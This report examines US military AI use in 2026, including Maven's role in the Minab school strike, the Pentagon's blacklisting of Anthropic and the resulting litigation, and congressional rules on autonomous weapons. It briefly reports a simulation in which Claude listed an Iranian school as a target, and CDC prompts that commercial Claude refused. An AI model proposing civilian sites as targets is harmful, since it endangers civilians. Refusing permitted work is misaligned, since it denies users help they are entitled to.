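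Besides spotting objects in pictures, Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one view of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It then identified which American unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed routes and munitions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that staff had previously done this work in eight or nine separate systems, moving detections between them by hand (KTVZ). Maven, made by Palantir, was also running Anthropic's model Claude during the campaign, according to Summers (2026) in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*.

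American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). These totals don't measure how long anyone spent on a target, because planners had drawn up much of the opening list in advance and many people worked at once. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence. He did not give a figure, so the evidence of brief review is less specific than it is for Lavender.

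Brief review is more of a concern when the software makes many mistakes. Pentagon data published in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. It may have improved since then. The war's best-known mistake, however, was not a failure to recognise objects in imagery, which is what these figures measure.

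Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the civilian in charge of the Pentagon, wanted more speed. He had announced an "AI-first" strategy in January and, according to the progressive outlet Common Dreams, scorned what he called "stupid rules of engagement". Two months into the war, he told a Senate committee that the United States had to stay ahead in AI and listed "targeting cycles" among its uses (Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026)). No public evidence suggests that officers were speeding up targeting against his wishes.

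### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168.

On 7 March President Trump said, without giving evidence, that Iran had struck the school. ProPublica notes that the next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated video of a Tomahawk striking beside the school, and that no party to the war other than the United States was known to have these missiles. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Central Command had taken the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still showed the school as part of a neighbouring base.

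Bloomberg interviewed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry and gave the most detailed account of the cause, which *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises. By 2017 a wall separated the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

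In early 2026, staff entered the site and other candidate targets into Maven, listing the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven recommended striking it on the first day. Some users trusted the software to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Work on the target list that once required hours was done in minutes. Bloomberg's sources said the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack also left less time to confirm targets. Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams, which had lost most of their staff, looked at the site.

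Three people described a more deliberate failure to CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development software had contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior military officials ignored them for "expediency". This seems to conflict with Bloomberg's report that users expected a warning and did not get one. Both accounts may be true if the warnings were in a program other than Maven, or if senior officials saw them and Maven's users did not. The distinction matters because trusting software too much is a mistake, while skipping a required check means breaking a rule or setting it aside.

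The UN mission blamed the United States more directly. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of an indiscriminate attack (Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). According to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission said the Americans had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site but did not verify it sufficiently. Pentagon officials have mentioned only a mislabelled building. If the intelligence about the commander prompted the strike, the old database entry may explain less of it than those officials suggest.

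"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, and the mission did not have the Pentagon's files. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council as unserious, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility. Neither offered another explanation. In June Trump had said that "nobody" attacked the school intentionally, but the mission accused the United States of recklessness, not of knowingly attacking a school.

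### Whether AI caused the mistake

No public evidence shows that an algorithm misclassified an image of the school as a base. People had put the wrong label in a database years before and had failed to correct it. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* based the conclusion in its title on unnamed sources. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* also described Claude as unlikely to be the main cause, since press reports had not tied this strike to the parts of Maven that used Claude.

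Bloomberg's later findings are consistent with this. Maven may have recommended the site without Claude's involvement, and may have repeated a human error rather than introduced one. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, Palantir added a feature that rechecks intelligence for inconsistencies, and the feature has reportedly caught some. This does not prove the old version was defective, but it suggests software could have caught the mistake.

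American forces made similar mistakes before they had such tools. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could make such errors happen faster. On the evidence so far, this is the most convincing account of AI's part at Minab. Maven helped staff act on an existing false assumption in a fraction of the usual time, and some of them took its recommendation as a sign that someone or something had checked.

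In a simulation published in November 2026, the testing company Vals ran repeated trials of Claude Opus 5.5, and in about seven out of ten the model listed a primary school in Iran among the targets, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). This is a reason to worry about using such a model for targeting, but the test cannot show what Maven or its users did in February.

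The available evidence suggests that Cooper's promise was kept at Minab. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That was his opinion, but Bloomberg's sources also described software that informed a human decision. A red line that required only human approval would have permitted this strike. But Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war has long required of every attacker.

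### Secrecy and the September hearing

Legislators still cannot say who skipped which check. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part Maven had played in the Iran school strike, but the Pentagon declined to answer publicly while its inquiry continued. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the release was then delayed because failures going back years needed more study (KEYT). Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections (EconoTimes). The elections took place on 3 November, and the report was still unpublished on 26 November (O'Connor).

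The complexity of the case may explain part of this delay, but leaders would probably have released the findings sooner if they had expected them to help. Most of what the public knows comes from anonymous officials, who may prefer to blame another agency, a contractor or a budget cut. Iran gains from the highest death toll and the harshest account of American motives.

In 2024 American forces carried out air strikes in Iraq and Syria with acknowledged help from AI. When asked later about civilian deaths in Iraq, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether it had used AI in the strikes concerned, according to Tech Policy Press. Software records can help civilian leaders monitor officers only if someone keeps them in a usable form and the Pentagon is willing to look for them.

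On 16 September, a day before the UN mission published its findings, witnesses told a hearing in Washington that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) appears to be the notice for this hearing. The commission, a body of the House of Representatives, can draw attention to a problem but has no power over legislation.

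Summers reaches a similar view from inside the profession. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. The second question has no fixed answer, so it takes time, and Summers thinks Western forces cannot keep their present standard of oversight at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree now, before the systems are fully in place, on which judgments must stay with people. Leaders seem more likely to set such a rule in peacetime than in the first hours of a war. But if CNN's sources are right, the military already had a check that would have spared the school, and senior officials skipped it to save time.

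## The American dispute over limits on military AI, 2025 and 2026

Pete Hegseth was trying to remove limits on military AI before the war with Iran began. In 2025 and 2026, he and President Trump punished a supplier that would not drop its restrictions, and Hegseth cut the staff who test weapons and try to prevent civilian deaths. Much of the pressure against limits came from civilians, and there is little public sign that officers had asked for it. One government over two years can't show how often civilian leaders behave this way. But the supplier sued, and the lawsuits revealed emails and memoranda that governments often keep secret for decades, so we know unusually well what these leaders wanted and what reasons they gave.

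### The January strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has called itself since September 2025, issued a new AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Hegseth, the department's civilian leader, told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks that an AI system won't behave as people intend. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". This was seven weeks before the attack on Iran, so wartime pressure can't explain the standard he set.

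Hegseth ordered the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not written into a statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, but it is unclear whether the board could waive it, because the strategy does not mention the directive and the directive gives its own waiver power to the deputy secretary. The strategy does list testing and certification among the possible obstacles. Michael is also one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, so he now had to both apply safeguards and remove barriers.

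In the strategy, Hegseth also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. A company that signs such a clause can't forbid any use the law allows. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon writes its own policy on them, so the clause leaves limits on these weapons to the Pentagon's civilian leaders, who can change them.

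### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since 2024. The best account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side contested. Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its rules for commercial customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon worked under these rules without complaint. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

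That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI models to the Pentagon's staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From December until early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract wording with Michael.

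Amodei gave a different reason for each prohibition. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people, though a good enough model would remove this objection. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people, so this concern would become more serious as models improved.

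Anthropic had little power to enforce either prohibition. After delivering a model for government use, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it off. If the Pentagon had broken the contract, the company might never have found out. The Atomic Energy Commission had much stronger control in the 1940s, when it had custody of nuclear weapons and could withhold the cores.

Fox News reports that a Pentagon spokesman denied seeking either of the forbidden uses, mass surveillance and weapons without human involvement. Officials could have meant this and still refused to promise it to a company. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Michael recalled that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Objecting to this was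 reasonable, because a commander under attack could hardly wait for a company's permission. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the two restrictions.

### The ultimatum and the blacklisting

Another disagreement concerned a military operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in the operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small website that quotes the later appeals ruling at length, reports that these questions made Michael doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

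Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from military contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

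Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for agencies that depended on them. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media. He also forbade companies that supply the military to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

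The United States attacked Iran the following day and used Claude in the campaign. Lin found no record of concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk before that week. Michael's four-page justification was dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. That day Michael described the company as hostile and as an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

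### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court while the case continued. Her ruling, posted online as *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, opens by describing the disagreement over whether Claude is ready for these uses.

On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. The judges did not want to make the military keep an unwanted AI supplier during "a significant ongoing military conflict", according to their reasoning as reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). They weighed this against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by MeriTalk. Trump and Hegseth had announced their decision the day before the war began, but the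 war made the judges less willing to interfere with that decision.

The courts' main rulings came less than a month apart.

| Issue | California court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | Section 3252, on the purchase of sensitive military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
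| Anthropic's motives | The judge found no real basis for fearing sabotage | Irrelevant, because the law concerns what a company does |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Justified by urgency, and any error was harmless |
| Result | Anthropic won on most of its claims | Designation stands |

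The courts disagreed partly because the two laws have different definitions, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But they also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin relied on Hegseth's statement and on a memorandum in which Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech but thought the Pentagon had acted because of the refused contract term instead.

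Anthropic refused the term and criticised the government in the same week, so the two motives are hard to separate. Lin's view better explains why Michael kept negotiating after calling the company an unacceptable danger. It gives less reason to think the Pentagon would have accepted the restrictions if Anthropic had stayed quiet, because Hegseth had ordered the new contract clause for all suppliers in January.

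The Pentagon's account of the danger also changed. In mid-March Michael said that Anthropic might switch off Claude or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it could not do this, the government emphasised the risk that a later version might contain harmful changes. That argument persuaded the appeals court. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that remain "trapped in amber", and Anthropic shapes each new version through training. Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days strengthens the argument, because the military would constantly depend on the supplier's latest work. But the same is true of any supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect.

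The majority also took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model that refuses an urgent request could lead to deaths. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that unwanted refusals can happen, but it did not involve the government version of Claude or the two restrictions in dispute.

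Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She thought the 2018 law was meant for deliberate and deceptive subversion and did not cover a company that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

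On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expected the court to grant the rehearing because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal the California ruling too.

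None of these appeals can restore the two restrictions. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. As of September, officials planned to move all classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Anthropic could clear its name and recover its other customers without changing how the Pentagon uses AI.

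### What other companies accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's statement. It accepted the use of its models for all lawful purposes, although it said it, like Anthropic, opposed mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The contract wording it published bars the Pentagon from letting the models independently direct such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI announced more wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

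The clause on weapons depends on the Pentagon's own rules. If the Pentagon loosened Directive 3000.09, the contract's limit could loosen too, depending on how a court read the contract's reference to the 2023 text. But OpenAI said it would run its models only on cloud servers, with its own safety systems and with cleared employees involved. That could give it more practical control than Anthropic had over models already delivered to the government. In a memorandum to employees that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater". He was attacking a competitor, and outsiders can't test how the safeguards work on a classified network.

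Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly agreed to allow all lawful uses earlier that week. In April, the press described a similar agreement with Google. Under its reported terms, Google's AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but the company had no right to veto lawful operations. A statement of intended use may influence engineers and officials, but it is much weaker than a prohibition.

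All four companies worked closely with the military. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the relationship using contracts that The Intercept, a news site, had to sue to obtain. Anthropic objected to two uses but did not refuse military work in general.

A supplier's limit can shut the government out of a use only if every capable supplier imposes it. Suppose there are four such suppliers, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is

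0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24.

In practice, companies influence one another's decisions. If one refuses and keeps its business, the others may feel safer refusing too, but if the government punishes the first to refuse, the others have a stronger reason to agree. Henderson's warning therefore matters even if the Pentagon never designates another company. We can't tell from the published terms how often this happens, because OpenAI and xAI had made their agreements before the courts ruled.

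### Elected officials or suppliers

The government's best argument is that decisions about lawful military uses of AI should rest with people who answer to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vital supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. His point doesn't depend on which party is in power. A supplier that can forbid autonomous attacks for good reasons could also forbid a justified operation because of pressure from a foreign investor.

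Feaver's principle that civilians are rightfully in charge even when they know less supports this argument. But Amodei accepted that the Pentagon "makes military decisions" and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He argued that his company knew how its model failed and should not sell the model for work it could not do reliably. An aircraft manufacturer can similarly refuse to certify a plane for an untested load without taking over the air force's decisions. The comparison is less convincing for surveillance, where the company objected to what the law allowed as well as to the model's reliability.

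Commercial interest may have influenced both parties. In its April order, the appeals court cited a comment that the $200 million Anthropic gave up might be excellent marketing. But Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. Marketing is therefore an unlikely explanation for its refusal, though the company may not have foreseen such a severe response.

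The principle of civilian authority justifies replacing Anthropic, which the company had offered to help with, but it is harder to see why the principle justifies the designation. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that the government could simply stop buying the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority replied that Claude was also part of contractors' products, and that checking every use would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. That is a fair reason to keep Claude out of military systems, but it does not support Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. Lin found that Hegseth had no power to order that.

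The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists outside briefs for Anthropic from former service secretaries, retired senior officers and 149 former judges. It lists only one for the Pentagon, Thayer's. These supporters chose to take part, and serving officers could not easily join them, so the briefs are not a survey of military opinion. But they do not support the idea that Hegseth was acting on behalf of officers who felt held back by the restrictions.

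The government's argument that elected officials should set the limits would be stronger if Congress had already written the important ones into law. "Any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and Congress had left much of the regulation of military AI to department policy.

### Cuts to the testers, lawyers and civilian-harm staff

Hegseth had begun reducing the Pentagon's internal checks well before his dispute with Anthropic. In February 2025 he dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the army and air force, saying he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks". Military lawyers advise commanders on whether they may legally attack a target. Dismissals like these show other military lawyers what might happen if they object, though a replacement may give equally honest advice.

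In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff by about half. Congress created the office in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions, independently of the services that buy them. He said the smaller office would avoid duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by a further two-thirds.

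Some duplication in weapons testing is probably wasteful, but autonomous weapons need more testing than most. Engineers must find out how the software behaves in situations they did not plan for, and new versions may behave differently. Officials who keep the rule requiring tests but remove the people who carry them out can still say the limit is in force. In Feaver's terms, the civilians were choosing to monitor less, so the services would face less risk of anyone catching a mistake.

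The civilian-harm staff shrank in a similar way. In 2022 Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, approved a plan to reduce civilian deaths, which created well over a hundred posts across the military. That December Congress required the Pentagon to keep the plan's main office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, so Hegseth could not abolish it by himself. But by the time of the Iran war most of the staff had gone, which left the office much less able to do its job.

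The same department expanded this work under Austin and cut it under Hegseth within about three years. American officers and the law of war changed little in that time, so the change of civilian leaders is the most likely cause. The comparison can't rule out that Austin would also have cut the work if he had faced a different enemy or a more dangerous war.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters and have some of the powers of a separate armed service. The team setting it up, Project Agincourt, reports directly to him. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October, according to a memorandum of 30 November described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets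 near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Congress must authorize a new command of this kind. The memorandum's two signatories wrote that if legislation was "not forthcoming", the secretary could delegate his existing powers. The Pentagon could then begin much of the work before Congress approved the command or attached conditions to it.

The approved mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons quickly and adapt them as the enemy changes. The published wording does not mention human judgment or limits on autonomy, though Directive 3000.09 would still apply. If Legro is right about military culture, officers whose careers and budgets depend on unmanned weapons will probably resist a limit more than other officers.

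A single headquarters could also make a limit easier to enforce, because civilians would know which commander to question and could allow only that headquarters to unlock a weapon's autonomous mode. Whether it does will depend on the powers Congress and Hegseth give the command, and nothing in its published mission suggests that they have planned for this.

### The Senate committee's rules

Meanwhile, Congress was considering limits that Hegseth could not remove alone. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which included rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Arms Control Today reports that most of the text of these rules came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

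The draft requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", the same phrase as in Directive 3000.09. It adds that people must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and return it to manual control if something fails. The weapon must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and create a central collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

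Putting the review into law would stop Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board from waiving it, because the board can waive only requirements that are not in a statute. Target records would make strikes easier to investigate. Supervision would be the hardest requirement to meet under jamming like that in Ukraine. Commanders would probably ask Congress or the courts to accept a loose reading of "supervise", such as having a person choose the area and time limit before launch.

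The committee assigned the testing office to make sure these weapons work against an enemy that adapts. The Pentagon proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Unless Congress also restores the money, the office would have more work and far fewer people to do it.

The draft flatly prohibits the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had proposed such a ban three years earlier, in 2023. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets as well, but the committee left that out. Under the draft, a president would have to make the decision to launch, but could choose from a list of targets that software had produced, with only minutes to question it.

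Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced rival bills, as did Senator Mark Kelly with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee adopted substantial parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill. That bill's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals, so it does less to address one of Anthropic's two objections. Anthropic's other objection concerned autonomous weapons, but the bill neither bans them nor requires a person to approve each attack. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and recommended its own version of a command for robotic and autonomous systems.

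Republican support for the text shows that some of the president's party were willing to put limits on military AI into law, four months after he had attacked a company for insisting on its own limits. The full Senate must still pass the bill, the two chambers must agree on a common text, and the president must sign it. Negotiators usually settle the final wording in December and often drop provisions that only one chamber wanted, so the June committee vote is weak evidence that these rules will become law.
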